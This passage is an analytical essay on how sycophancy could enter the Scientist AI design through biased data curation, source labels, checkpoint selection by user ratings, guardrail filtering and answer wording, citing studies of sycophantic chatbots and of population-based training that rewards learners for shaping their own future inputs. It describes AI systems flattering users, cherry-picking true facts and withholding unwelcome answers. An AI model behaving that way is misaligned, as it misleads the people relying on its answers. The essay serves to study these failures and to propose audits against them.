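A more dependable remedy would be for developers to log everything they exclude and add the log to the dataset. The log wouldn't have to reproduce the excluded material, which might be confidential or under copyright. In the example, the total number of studies and the rule for removing some of them were enough. The number alone wouldn't have been enough, because if four studies had gone missing at random, 0.84 would be the right answer.

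Such a log would also help an auditor. The design requires a neutral dataset, but the auditor can't check neutrality by reading only the studies that remain.

Bengio and colleagues leave "data-selection attacks" outside their analysis, but they expect that labelling records as factual statements or communication acts will make such attacks harder. The labels do help when someone adds material. If a supplement company published a thousand testimonials, each would enter the training data as an assertion from that company, and the Predictor could learn to give them little weight.

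The labels don't help in the same way when studies are removed. Even if every label on the six remaining studies is correct, the Predictor has no record of the missing four to interpret.

### Labels on sources

Developers can also keep all ten studies and change how much each one counts. Bengio and colleagues expect the details attached to each communication act to help the Predictor judge how reliable the act's source is. A development team might also add its own labels, such as "high-quality source" or "disputed", which could help when the Predictor has little evidence about a source's record.

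It could also introduce the same bias as deletion. Suppose the team marks the six unsupportive studies as weak, and the Predictor consequently treats each as having only a 0.55 probability of reaching the correct conclusion, down from 0.7. The four supportive studies keep their full weight. The odds become

(7/3)⁴ × (0.45/0.55)⁶ ≈ 8.9

and the probability is 0.90. That is higher than the 0.84 that resulted from deleting four studies, because the labels weaken all six.

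Some studies deserve a low weight, and labeling them that way improves the Predictor. But labels that depend on whether people like the findings are a source of sycophancy. This can happen without any dishonesty, because most studies have flaws in their methods, and a curator who is surprised by an unwelcome result may look harder for them.

The effect depends on how the developers store the label. If they record that "the curation team rated this laboratory unreliable in March", the label is a communication act, and the Predictor can compare the team's past ratings with later results to learn how reliable those ratings are. If the developers instead record "this laboratory is unreliable" as a factual statement, the Predictor has to treat it as true. Comparing ratings with results requires claims that someone eventually settles, so it would work better for weather forecasts than for claims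 about nutrition.

This part of the design needs careful testing because language models may misuse information about a source's reliability. In the multiple-choice study, one suggestion came from a stranger who was almost always wrong about such things. On a question with four options, the stranger's choice of B should have lowered the probability a model assigned to B, but it raised that probability in every checkpoint. The base models gave the stranger's claim about the same weight as a sentence that only mentioned B, and later training led them to discount it only slightly. A Predictor that learned to use reliability labels this badly could be persuaded by sources labeled unreliable.

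### Claims recorded as fact

The distinction between factual statements and communication acts gives developers even more influence. Bayes' rule conditions on every factual statement in the dataset, so the posterior gives each one a probability of 1, which no later study can lower.

Bengio and colleagues intend to reserve the factual form mainly for measurements, computations and proofs. They also say that designers may give some scientific statements a factual meaning, and one of their examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun. Few people would object to that example, but it is harder to decide which other scientific statements should qualify. A team could regard "moderate exercise improves sleep" as settled science and still disagree about the supplement.

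When developers wrongly record a claim as fact, they also make sources that correctly denied it look less reliable. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are right only 50% of the time. A laboratory chosen at random is then right 70% of the time, as in the supplement example. Suppose this laboratory finds that the supplement has no effect, but the developers have recorded as a fact that it improves memory. The laboratory now appears to have made a mistake, and the probability that it is careful falls from 0.50 to 0.17.

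The same laboratory then reports that a second supplement doesn't work either. This report should lower the probability that the second supplement works from 0.50 to 0.30, but the Predictor returns 0.43 because it now rates the laboratory as less reliable. One false "fact" has made the estimate for an unrelated product too high, and it would do the same for other claims that the laboratory tested.

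Developers can create a bias in the opposite way by being too strict with unwelcome results. Suppose they enter the four supportive results as measurements, but enter the six unsupportive ones as reports that a research team obtained them. The Predictor assumes that a team reports its result correctly 80% of the time and reports the opposite otherwise. Each unsupportive report now divides the odds by

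(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.62/0.38 ≈ 1.63

where it previously divided them by 2.33. The probability that the supplement improves memory rises from 0.16 to 0.61. The developers have removed nothing and recorded nothing false. They could defend the stricter treatment of any one study, because somebody did report each result, but the same is true of the supportive studies.

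Bengio and colleagues expect the labelling process to make rare errors. They recommend checks on data quality, and greater uncertainty or abstention where safety is at stake. These measures are a reasonable response to errors that affect welcome and unwelcome findings equally, since many of them will cancel out. They are weaker against a consistent bias, which would accumulate across the dataset and might not make any individual record look suspicious. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their defences don't rule out attacks that systematically affect the labelling software or the distribution of the training data.

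The labelling software could also introduce bias. Bengio and colleagues describe the labelling as automated but don't provide a completed algorithm. If developers used a language model to decide what counts as a measurement or which sources to trust, its tendency to defer could influence the evidence even though the Predictor had never been a chat assistant. For example, a model that gives extra weight to claims when users insist on them might do the same when authors write insistently.

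Developers could test for this with a variation on the attribution test. They would give the labelling software two copies of a study, identical except that one found an effect and the other found none. The software should include both copies or neither, rate their sources the same way and record them in the same form. Human curators could make these decisions from the description of the method, before they see the result. Neither precaution requires anyone to know whether the supplement works, so developers could use both on unsettled claims. Developers would still miss a bias that enters earlier, when a company funds only research it expects to like or researchers leave a disappointing result unpublished.

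## Choosing between checkpoints

Even with untouched data and an honest objective, developers must choose one version to release from the many checkpoints a training run saves, and usually from several runs. If they choose the version people like best, approval shapes the Predictor even though no ratings were used to update its weights.

Selection works whenever versions of a model differ in ways that affect their scores. Gradient descent calculates how to adjust each weight, while selection only compares finished versions, so selection wastes most of the computing power spent on the ones it rejects. But it can favor any property that affects the score, including properties the training objective doesn't measure. If each new batch of versions starts from the last winner, selection becomes a slow second training process with its own objective.

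### Population-based training in 2020

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection could produce behaviour that ordinary training doesn't. Their example is a news recommender that predicts clicks. It can make its predictions more accurate by learning its readers' tastes, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call the incentive to change the readership hidden if the learner wouldn't act on it however long it trained.

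In the first task, a learner guesses two random numbers each round and tries to minimise the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each in that round is zero. But if its guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, and therefore fully predictable. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected error. Gradient descent on that error doesn't account for the benefit in the next round.

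The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

A learner that defects gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current reward should defect. The researchers want it to defect here, because this shows that it isn't giving up present reward to improve its future circumstances.

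Learners trained normally almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, then randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate. The individual learners kept the same short-sighted objective, but large populations now often failed. Failures became more common as the population grew from 10 to 100 to 1,000 learners, and as the intervals between rounds of copying got shorter.

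Some populations failed even when the outer loop copied learners after every round and scored them on that round alone. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to habit. A learner that defects now has usually defected before, so it typically earns −1/2, while a habitual cooperator earns 0. A cooperator that switches to defection earns 1/2 for one round, and the outer loop may copy it. If the copy replaces a cooperator, it also earns 1/2 in its first round. But any learner that keeps defecting then drops to −1/2, below the cooperators. A short user trial could likewise favour a version because of an effect it had on its users before the trial began.

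The third experiment used a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article raised readers' interest in its subject, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Each recommender was a small network that learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate of 20 recommenders with a copy of the most accurate, and did nothing else. Over 20 trials, this copying made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and increased the total change in their interests. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically dominated the site's audience.

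This experiment is the most like a release decision, because the outer loop only kept the winners, but it has two limits. The researchers built the site so that any recommender changes its readers, which means the experiment shows that selection increased the change, not that it created it. Also, at equal accuracy, the selected recommenders changed readers more only once accuracy passed 60%, and changed them less below that.

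The winners were also the most accurate recommenders, not the best liked, so the result supports the Scientist AI ban on choosing checkpoints by their errors after deployment more directly than a ban on choosing them by approval. Selection by ratings doesn't depend on changing readers, since the ratings already measure what people like.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that makes its surroundings easier leaves the benefit to the next one. This brought behaviour on both simple tasks close to ordinary, though in populations of ten with copying after every round, learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. It made no noticeable difference on the news site. The researchers think it suits that site badly because the copies end up with different readers, who need different recommendations.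 It would probably do even less against flattery, because a flattering version immediately earns a good rating from whoever is reading.

These were tiny learners, and later work hasn't settled whether large models behave similarly. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a forum post by one of the 2020 authors, proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma task to language models. It notes that the task was meant for evaluating learning algorithms, so researchers would first need a way to tell a finished language model what its goal is. A model might also cooperate only because it imitates people who plan ahead. Researchers could avoid both problems by testing the Scientist AI training procedure itself. They would train many small Predictors, choose some by their results with simulated users and others by their loss on fixed data, and compare the two groups.

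### How much candidates differ

Selection can't do much if the candidates are nearly the same. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) offers some evidence on how much they can differ. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on a mixture of ordinary instructions and deliberately sycophantic answers. In some runs, they added a fixed vector associated with sycophancy to the model's internal activations during training and removed it before testing. The vector already supplied some of the sycophancy in the example answers, so the weights had less of it to learn.

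At one strength, this adjustment lowered the largest model's share of flattering answers by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The two versions' refusal rates for harmful requests differed by only 1.7 points. A release team that looked only at refusals could have considered the versions equally good and let users decide between them.

That gap is probably much larger than most teams would see, since the examples were sycophantic and the researchers designed the adjustment to affect sycophancy. Wang and colleagues also used a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, so their result shows how much a training setting can matter but not how much two runs differ by chance. Huang and Cai found sharp differences between models built on the same base, but the later training of those models also differed.

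To measure how much a Predictor's lean towards welcome claims varies by seed, one would have to train the same design perhaps 20 times with different seeds and test each version. This would be affordable at a small scale, and the size of most of the effects below depends on that variation.

### The effect of a single choice

The figures in this part and the next are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose developers train K independent candidates and release the one with the best ratings, and that ratings correlate 0.3 with agreeableness. If both follow a normal distribution, the released candidate's expected agreeableness is 0.3 times its expected lead over the average rating. Both columns are in standard deviations above the average candidate.

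| Candidates | Winner's rating | Winner's agreeableness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 1,000 less than doubles the effect. The spread between candidates matters more. If the candidates' average leans towards welcome claims have a standard deviation of 0.01 in probability, the best of 20 will lean about 0.006 further than the average candidate. If the standard deviation is 0.05, it will lean 0.028 further. Both differences are much smaller than the shift from 0.60 to 0.70 in the coffee example.

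Checkpoints from one run share most of their errors, so they aren't independent. If ratings and agreeableness each correlate 0.9 between checkpoints, the effect of choosing among 20 falls from 0.56 to 0.18. Noisy ratings also weaken the effect. If half the variation in measured ratings is noise unrelated to the candidates, the correlation between ratings and agreeableness drops from 0.3 to 0.21, and the effect drops from 0.56 to 0.40. A developer who runs a larger user trial to reduce the noise will therefore select more strongly for agreeableness. If raters prefer candid answers, the correlation is negative and the winner is less agreeable than average. Shapira and colleagues saw effects in both directions when they kept the best-rated of several answers.

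Another limit doesn't depend on normal distributions. The winner can have a trait only if at least one of the K candidates has it, and the chance of that is at most K times the chance that a single candidate does. If a candidate has a one-in-a-trillion chance of having some elaborate harmful strategy, the winner among 20 candidates has at most a one-in-50-billion chance of having it, however the developers choose. The Scientist AI safety bound likewise remains adequate when multiplied by 20.

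Common traits get no such protection. If one candidate in ten has a noticeable tilt towards welcome answers, the chance that at least one of 20 independent candidates has it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Choosing between candidates by rating can then favor the tilt. If the tilt raises a candidate's rating by one standard deviation on average, the developers will release a version with the tilt about 36% of the time, compared with 10% if they picked at random.

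### Accumulation across releases

A small effect may add up if developers repeat the choice. Suppose the 20 candidates for each release start from the weights of the last winner and vary around it as much as the first batch varied. Choosing the best liked then adds 0.56 standard deviations every time. Training on the honest objective works against this by removing some share c of the tilt that the last version passed on. The tilt after each release is

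new tilt = (1 − c) × old tilt + 0.56

| Share of the old tilt removed (c) | After 1 release | After 5 | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Half | 0.56 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| A tenth | 0.56 | 2.29 | 5.60 |
| None | 0.56 | 2.80 | Keeps growing |

The first row covers retraining from scratch, because new random weights carry nothing over. Otherwise, the result depends on how well further training corrects the tilt. Mild tilts raise the loss very little, so training may correct them slowly.

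Developers can also pass on a tilt through the settings. If last year's winner used an unusual learning rate, data mixture or prior, the team will probably start from those choices this year, even with new weights. Suppose settings account for half the variation in agreeableness and chance for the rest. Then 0.28 of the 0.56 carries over. If the team keeps trying new settings around each winner, the tilt after five releases is 5 × 0.28 + 0.28, or about 1.7 standard deviations. To prevent this, developers would have to return to settings they chose without looking at ratings.

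Repeated selection can also get around the limit on rare traits. If a trait has twelve parts, and each appears independently in one candidate in ten, all twelve appear together in one candidate in a trillion. But if every part improves ratings by itself, and each release starts from the last winner, the developers can collect the parts one at a time. With 20 candidates per release, at least one has a particular missing part 88% of the time, so adding the parts in a fixed order would take about 14 releases if the top-rated candidate always had the next part whenever any candidate did.

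Choosing between checkpoints by their ratings can produce a general habit of optimism, because optimism can raise ratings one topic at a time. Rosier answers about diets please some users, rosier answers about investments please others, and neither depends on the other. An elaborate plan to cause harm probably can't arise this way, because most of its parts wouldn't raise ratings until the rest were in place.

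This gives developers another reason to start each version from new weights. The safety bound is based on the number of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised networks, so it doesn't directly apply to a run that starts from a network that its users chose.

### Choices that nobody calls selection

The April 2025 ChatGPT update went through a formal user trial, but most selection is less visible. Researchers stop a run because its early answers look strange. They restart another with a lower learning rate and keep it because its answers seem more sensible. A manager informally tries two versions and prefers one. Testing five learning rates with four data mixtures produces 20 candidates, even if the team doesn't think of them that way.

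In an example from the forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely as others to pass a test. A model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned, because passing doubles the odds. Bayes' rule can be used in the same way to estimate the effect of choosing a checkpoint by taste.

Suppose one candidate in ten leans towards welcome answers, and such a candidate is twice as likely as the others to pass each informal check. The share of these candidates among the survivors rises from 10% to 18% after one check, 31% after two and 47% after three, assuming the checks are independent apart from this shared bias. This could happen even if none of the three people doing the checks wanted a flattering Predictor, since each may have found the gloomier versions less convincing.

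A team's taste can also be right. In April 2025, the OpenAI staff who found the new version slightly off were right, even though users' ratings favored it. Forbidding developers from looking at the answers would therefore be a mistake. It is safer to let a person's impression start an investigation, and to reject the version only if the investigation finds an error on data that don't depend on anyone's taste.

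### Choosing by fixed data

Bengio and colleagues let developers choose between checkpoints only by measures calculated from the fixed dataset. For a Predictor, the natural measure is the logarithmic loss on held-out statements whose truth is already known. A tilt raises the expected loss, so choosing checkpoints by this measure works against sycophancy.

The score is not very sensitive to small tilts, however. Suppose the correct probability for a set of welcome statements is p, and one version is right while another answers p + δ. To separate them by two standard errors, developers need roughly

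n = 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

independent statements. With p = 0.60, a tilt of 0.10 takes about 380 statements, a tilt of 0.05 takes 1,500 and a tilt of 0.01 takes 38,000. Below some size, the candidates will look tied, and something else will decide between them.

A more direct test compares the average probability the predictor gave the welcome statements with the share that came true, and it needs only a quarter as many statements. Developers have to ask people which statements are welcome, but people's preferences don't affect what counts as a good answer.

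It may be wise not to use this second test to choose a version. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on misalignment detectors, argues that how well developers can measure alignment depends on what they don't train on. Using a test to choose among 20 versions makes it less reliable, though much less so than training on it, and the winner's score will still be partly luck. Developers could choose by the loss, then use the welcome statements as a final check and look for the cause if the chosen version fails.

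Fixed data won't help much if developers choose the measure after they have seen the ratings. Suppose users have a favourite among 20 candidates, and the team can choose from ten respectable measures that are unrelated to each other and to users' preferences. The chance that the favourite comes first on at least one of them is

1 − (19/20)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The team could then release it and truthfully report that it had the best score on a fixed measure. To prevent this, developers should write down the measure before training starts, along with a margin within which they will treat candidates as tied. They should break ties at random, which on average favours no trait.

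Held-out statements should also concern events that no earlier version could have influenced. An earlier version's answers may have helped make some statements come true after its release, as in the bank-run example. A candidate that inherited that version's errors could then score well on outcomes those errors helped cause, much as the habitual cooperators benefited from their own past moves.

### How an outsider could check

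An auditor who has only the released Predictor can't tell how its developers chose it. A version that is 0.56 standard deviations more agreeable than average is unremarkable, since even without selection 29% of candidates would be at least that agreeable. Bengio and colleagues define their ban in terms of the training process, so an auditor needs records of that process.

If developers kept all the candidates, an auditor could rank them by agreeableness. Without selection for that trait, the released version should come from the most agreeable quarter about one time in four, and the chance of this happening in five independent releases in a row is 1 in 1,024. Milder selection takes much longer to detect. If it raised agreeableness by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, an auditor would need about 13 releases before the average was two standard errors above zero.

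Repeating the decision is quicker. Before training begins, developers would give the auditor their selection rule and a list of planned runs, as medical researchers register a trial before they know its results. They would also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint as they saved it, so that nobody could later swap one file for another unnoticed. After the release, the auditor would apply the rule to the fingerprinted checkpoints and see whether the result matches the checkpoint the developers released. This requires access to the weights and the held-out data, but no judgment about whether the answers are flattering.

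Developers could still leave some runs off the list. To find them, the auditor could compare the computing time the listed runs should have used with the total in the company's bills or data-centre logs. This would make large abandoned runs hard to hide, but small pilot runs, which teams often use to choose the settings for the large ones, would still be easy to hide. Developers should therefore register pilot experiments too, and give the reason for stopping each one.

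Separating the people who choose the checkpoint from the people who run user trials would help with what the records miss. Those choosing the checkpoint wouldn't see user ratings until they had committed to a version, and those running the trials would test only that version. The trial staff could still report that users disliked it and investigate why, but they wouldn't have a more popular candidate to replace it with. The auditor could check this separation from access logs, but couldn't tell from them whether colleagues had discussed the ratings in conversation.

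## Filtering and presenting the answers

Users see only the answers that the Scaffold releases. Even if developers follow every rule about data, training and checkpoints, a filter could leave users with a flattering picture by hiding unwelcome probabilities without changing any of them.

### The computed answer and the released answer

Bengio and colleagues write Q(y | x) for the number the Predictor computes and Q̃(y | x) for what the Scaffold releases. This is either a number or the symbol "noprediction", which the Predictor never returns.

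LawZero gives the example of a user who submits the statement that a certain procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor returns 55%. Before releasing this number, the Scaffold asks how likely a designated harm would be if the user saw it, and gets 30%. It also asks how likely the same harm would be if the user got no answer. The Guardrail compares the two in log-odds:

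rise in risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

If the rise reaches a threshold α, the user receives "noprediction". A fall in risk counts as a rise of zero. If the second probability were 5%, an invented figure, the rise would be 2.1, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer.

The 55% is honest either way. But the user can't tell from "noprediction" whether the Predictor computed 0.55 or 0.02.

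### Hiding the low answers

The following figures are an illustration. A user hopes that 100 claims are true. The Predictor correctly gives 50 of them a probability of 0.8 and the other 50 a probability of 0.2. The Scaffold withholds 30 of the low answers, choosing them without any further information about which claims are true. The average of the 70 released answers is

(50 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2) / 70 ≈ 0.63

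while the average of all 100 is 0.50.

The released probabilities remain calibrated. About 40 of the 50 claims at 0.8 will turn out true, as will about 4 of the 20 claims at 0.2. An auditor who compared these probabilities with outcomes would find nothing wrong, even when checking welcome and unwelcome statements separately. To detect the filtering, the auditor would have to compare how often the Scaffold releases high and low answers. Here it releases 100% of the high answers and 40% of the low ones.

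The damage depends on whether the user knows that answers are missing. Someone who typed in all 100 questions sees 30 refusals, but someone who gets a weekly digest about their investments may not know that anything was left out, and will probably conclude that most of their hopes are well founded.

### How true examples can mislead a rational person

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a problem of sampling. In their model, a person has some data, forms beliefs about which rule produced it, and tells a chatbot one hypothesis, h*. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the real process. The sycophantic one draws its example from p(d | h*), the examples one would expect if the hypothesis were true. The person assumes that the example came from the real process and applies Bayes' rule:

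new belief in h ∝ p(example | h) × old belief in h

Averaged over many people, belief in each hypothesis stays the same, because the examples confirm the hypothesis each person named, whether it is right or wrong. But each person who keeps getting such examples becomes more and more certain of their hypothesis.

This can happen quickly. Suppose the real rule is "any three even numbers", and a user gives equal odds to that rule and to "three even numbers rising by two". Suppose also that one in ten even triples rises by two (an invented figure). A triple such as 8-10-12 is then ten times as likely under the narrow rule. If the user updates correctly but wrongly assumes that nobody selected the examples, one such triple raises the narrow rule's probability from 0.50 to 0.91, and a second raises it to 0.99. A randomly chosen first example would probably have refuted the narrow rule, since nine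 in ten even triples don't fit it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, with a variant of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and the chatbot supplied the new sequences. The researchers assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, four of which appear in the table.

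| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that contradicted the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth version had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

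The confirming examples were all true, in that they fitted the real rule, but they still made people more confident, including those who never found the rule. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the one instructed to confirm, and Batista and Griffiths infer that it tends to choose confirming examples by default.

The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is much clearer, although 16% of the people shown random sequences left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those shown confirming ones. Even if everyone in the random-sequence group who left had failed to find the rule, that group's success rate would still be about 25%.

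People did better with random examples than with examples chosen to contradict them. A Scaffold that selected bad news to offset users' optimism might therefore help them less than one that didn't filter answers at all. However, the puzzle was abstract and had low stakes, and participants received examples rather than probabilities, so the size of the effect may be quite different for users of a Predictor.

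Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a similar process over conversations of 100 rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion about whether vaccines are safe, and the chatbot picks one of two facts to mention. Vaccines are in fact safe, and each fact has a 40% chance of suggesting danger. A chatbot that may not lie, but always picks the fact that best supports the user, can mention a worrying fact unless both are reassuring. If the user thinks vaccines are dangerous, she therefore hears a worrying fact

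1 − 0.6² = 64%

of the time. If she takes these facts for a fair sample, her belief drifts further from the truth. Forcing the simulated chatbot to be truthful made false certainty less common but didn't eliminate it.

### What counts as harm

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harmful event to the designers and call it "an important and very difficult normative question". Their safety theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, but the Guardrail will apply its rule to whatever event the designers name, so if they name user disappointment, it will filter answers by how likely users are to approve of them.

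Suppose a novelist asks whether a publisher will accept her book, and the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05. The table applies the Guardrail's rule to this question and to the toxin question, with a threshold of 1. The 0.30 comes from LawZero's example, and the other figures are invented.

| Question | Designated harm | Probability if released | Probability if withheld | Rise in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
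| Toxin | Someone makes the toxin | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| Novel | The user is disappointed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| Novel | "The user is harmed" | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Toxin | Someone makes the toxin or the user is disappointed | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

The novelist's answer scores higher than the toxin answer because the rule measures only how much more likely the event becomes, not how bad it is. An answer of 0.80 wouldn't have disappointed her, so the Guardrail would have released it.

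The third row shows what can happen if the designers choose a vague phrase. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to allow for several readings of the harm, so that a dangerous reading makes the Guardrail more cautious. Here the Predictor gives only a 10% probability that "harmed" includes disappointment. That divides both probabilities by ten, but the rise in log-odds falls only from 2.6 to 1.8, which is still above the threshold of 1, so the Guardrail withholds the answer. The Guardrail applies its designers' kind aim to honest bad news, as an automated judge did in an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They told the judge to reward values such as supportiveness, and the model trained on its grades agreed inappropriately more often.

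In the last row, the designers combine both harms into a single event. The toxin question leaves the user disappointed half the time whether or not the Scaffold answers, and this common, mild harm masks the rare, serious one. The rise drops to 0.5, so the Guardrail releases the toxin answer. Designers who care mainly about catastrophes therefore also have a reason to leave disappointment out of the definition, or at least to give it a separate threshold.

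Developers can't simply ignore distress, because bad news may endanger someone in crisis. But they could designate a specific event, such as an attempt at self-harm, that an ordinary disappointing answer would hardly ever cause.

The definition also determines whether the filter treats users differently. The Predictor is stateless, but Bengio and colleagues allow the context for the harm estimate to include a user's earlier queries. If those queries show that the novelist has high hopes, the Guardrail will forecast more disappointment for her than for a literary agent who asks the same question. The agent then gets the answer 0.05 while the novelist gets no answer, although the Predictor would have computed the same number for both.

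This choice matters most for the product that LawZero plans to build first. LawZero wants Scientist AI to analyse other AI systems' responses and block harmful ones, and The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a tool attached to existing models. Users wouldn't see the Predictor's probabilities. Another company's language model would write every answer, and the Guardrail would only filter them. If the designated harms included upsetting users but not misleading them, the Guardrail would block candid answers and let flattering ones pass.

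### Forecasts that make themselves true

As the bank-run example showed, several forecasts may be correct once released, and the Scaffold may choose the safer one. A developer could instead choose the one that the customer prefers. Suppose a company asks how likely its new product is to succeed. Shops will stock the product if the system publishes 0.70 but not if it publishes 0.30, so either forecast would be about right once published. The developer can release 0.70, which the company prefers, without losing accuracy, but the shops, and a rival that would have benefited from 0.30, have no influence over that choice.

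There is also a way to release a number that is too high. Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold use approximate solutions, in which the released number q only has to be close to the prediction that the Predictor makes after taking the release into account. If that prediction moves by s for every unit change in q, and the developers allow a gap of up to ε, then q can differ from the exact solution by about

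ε / |1 − s|

For a claim that the forecast can't influence, s = 0, and a tolerance of 0.02 allows an error of only 0.02. If s = 0.8, the same tolerance allows an error of 0.10. If the exact answer were 0.60, for example, the Scaffold could release 0.70 and still pass its check. To prevent this, developers could have the Scaffold search for the exact solution or choose at random among the answers that pass.

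### Choosing the explanation and the words

The Explainer can propose several sets of statements that bear on a question. The Predictor evaluates each set, and the system averages the results. The system can also show the statements to the user as an explanation. Suppose the Predictor evaluates four sets and gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50 that Extract E shortens a cold, for an average of 0.20. The Scaffold could report that average accurately but show only the fourth set, which might describe a plausible way for the extract to work. The user might then believe this hopeful argument despite the low probability.

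Bengio and colleagues argue that training penalises a rationale that merely looks plausible, because the probabilities of its statements would be inconsistent. This should help against invented explanations, but all four sets here are honest. Choosing the most pleasant set is cherry-picking, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines as presenting only the facts that support one narrative and omitting readily available facts that contradict it. This choice is also the part of the design most like the number puzzle, because the user receives true examples that someone else has selected.

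Language models' written reasoning suggests that such selection would be hard to notice. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examined cases in which three models reasoned their way to the answer a user favoured. On questions with a correct answer, the reasoning most often began by supporting another answer or none, then abruptly switched. On subjective questions, the main pattern was one-sided reasoning. This is harder for a careful reader to catch than a sudden switch, because noticing a missing argument requires knowing that it exists. Developers could avoid the problem by showing all the sets with their probabilities, or by picking one at random.

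Many products would also use a language model to turn the number into a sentence. It could report 0.20 as "Extract E probably won't help" or as "there is a real chance that Extract E will help". Both are defensible, but a reader could easily take the second to mean 0.40. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list several ways a reply can agree inappropriately without saying "you're right", including leaving out relevant concerns, agreeing through hedging, and matching the user's degree of certainty. An assistant trained to sound warm may do all of these when it presents the Predictor's answers, even if the Predictor itself never learned to.

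Displaying the probability beside the sentence that reports it would help. Developers could also hide the user's message from the model that writes the sentence, so that it couldn't adapt the wording to the user's hopes. To test the wording, they could give the model the same probability with a hopeful message and with a sceptical one, then ask people to guess the probability from each sentence alone. If the guesses are higher for the hopeful message, the wording is sycophantic.

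### Is readable code a sufficient defence?

A defender of the design could reply that none of this makes the Predictor dishonest. The filter is a few lines of code that an auditor can read, whereas a habit of flattery learned in training is spread across the network's weights.

This is a strong defence in one respect. An auditor can run the Scaffold with and without the filter and compare the answers, which measures the filter's effect exactly even if nobody knows which claims are true. Developers can also undo the damage by deleting the filter, whereas they would have to retrain a Predictor fine-tuned on ratings and might not know how much its answers had changed.

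But an auditor can understand the code without knowing what effect it will have. A line that withholds an answer if the estimated harm is too high is easy to understand, but whether "harm" covers the novelist's disappointment depends on how the Predictor interprets the word. To find out, the auditor would have to test the line on many ordinary questions that have unwelcome answers. The model that writes the sentences is no more readable than any other neural network.

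An honest Predictor can make an approval filter more effective by accurately forecasting which answers will disappoint users. With poor forecasts, the filter would withhold some welcome answers and release some unwelcome ones. The Scientist AI rules require developers to make the filter's criteria explicit and have them audited, but an explicit preference for welcome answers still misleads the people who receive them.

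### What disclosure could repair

If users learn which answers are missing and why, they can correct for some of the selection. In the example with 100 claims, a user who knows that the Scaffold withheld 30 answers, all of them low, can work out that each missing answer was 0.2 and that the average was 0.50. Knowing only how many answers are missing isn't enough, as with the deleted supplement studies.

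In practice, "noprediction" could have several causes. Suppose the Scaffold also withheld 10 of the 100 answers for genuine safety reasons, five of them high and five low. The 40 missing answers would then average

(35 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.8) / 40 ≈ 0.28

and a user who saw "noprediction" couldn't tell a hopeless claim from a promising but dangerous one. Giving a reason each time would solve this, except where the reason itself is dangerous. If the Scaffold withheld toxin answers only when the procedure was likely to work, telling the user so would confirm that it was. For such questions, developers could withhold every answer, whatever the number, and publish totals later.

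A general warning helps less than a precise rule. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. She was less likely to become certain of something false, but it could still happen. They note that two real users who became deluded in long chatbot conversations had both come to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued anyway.

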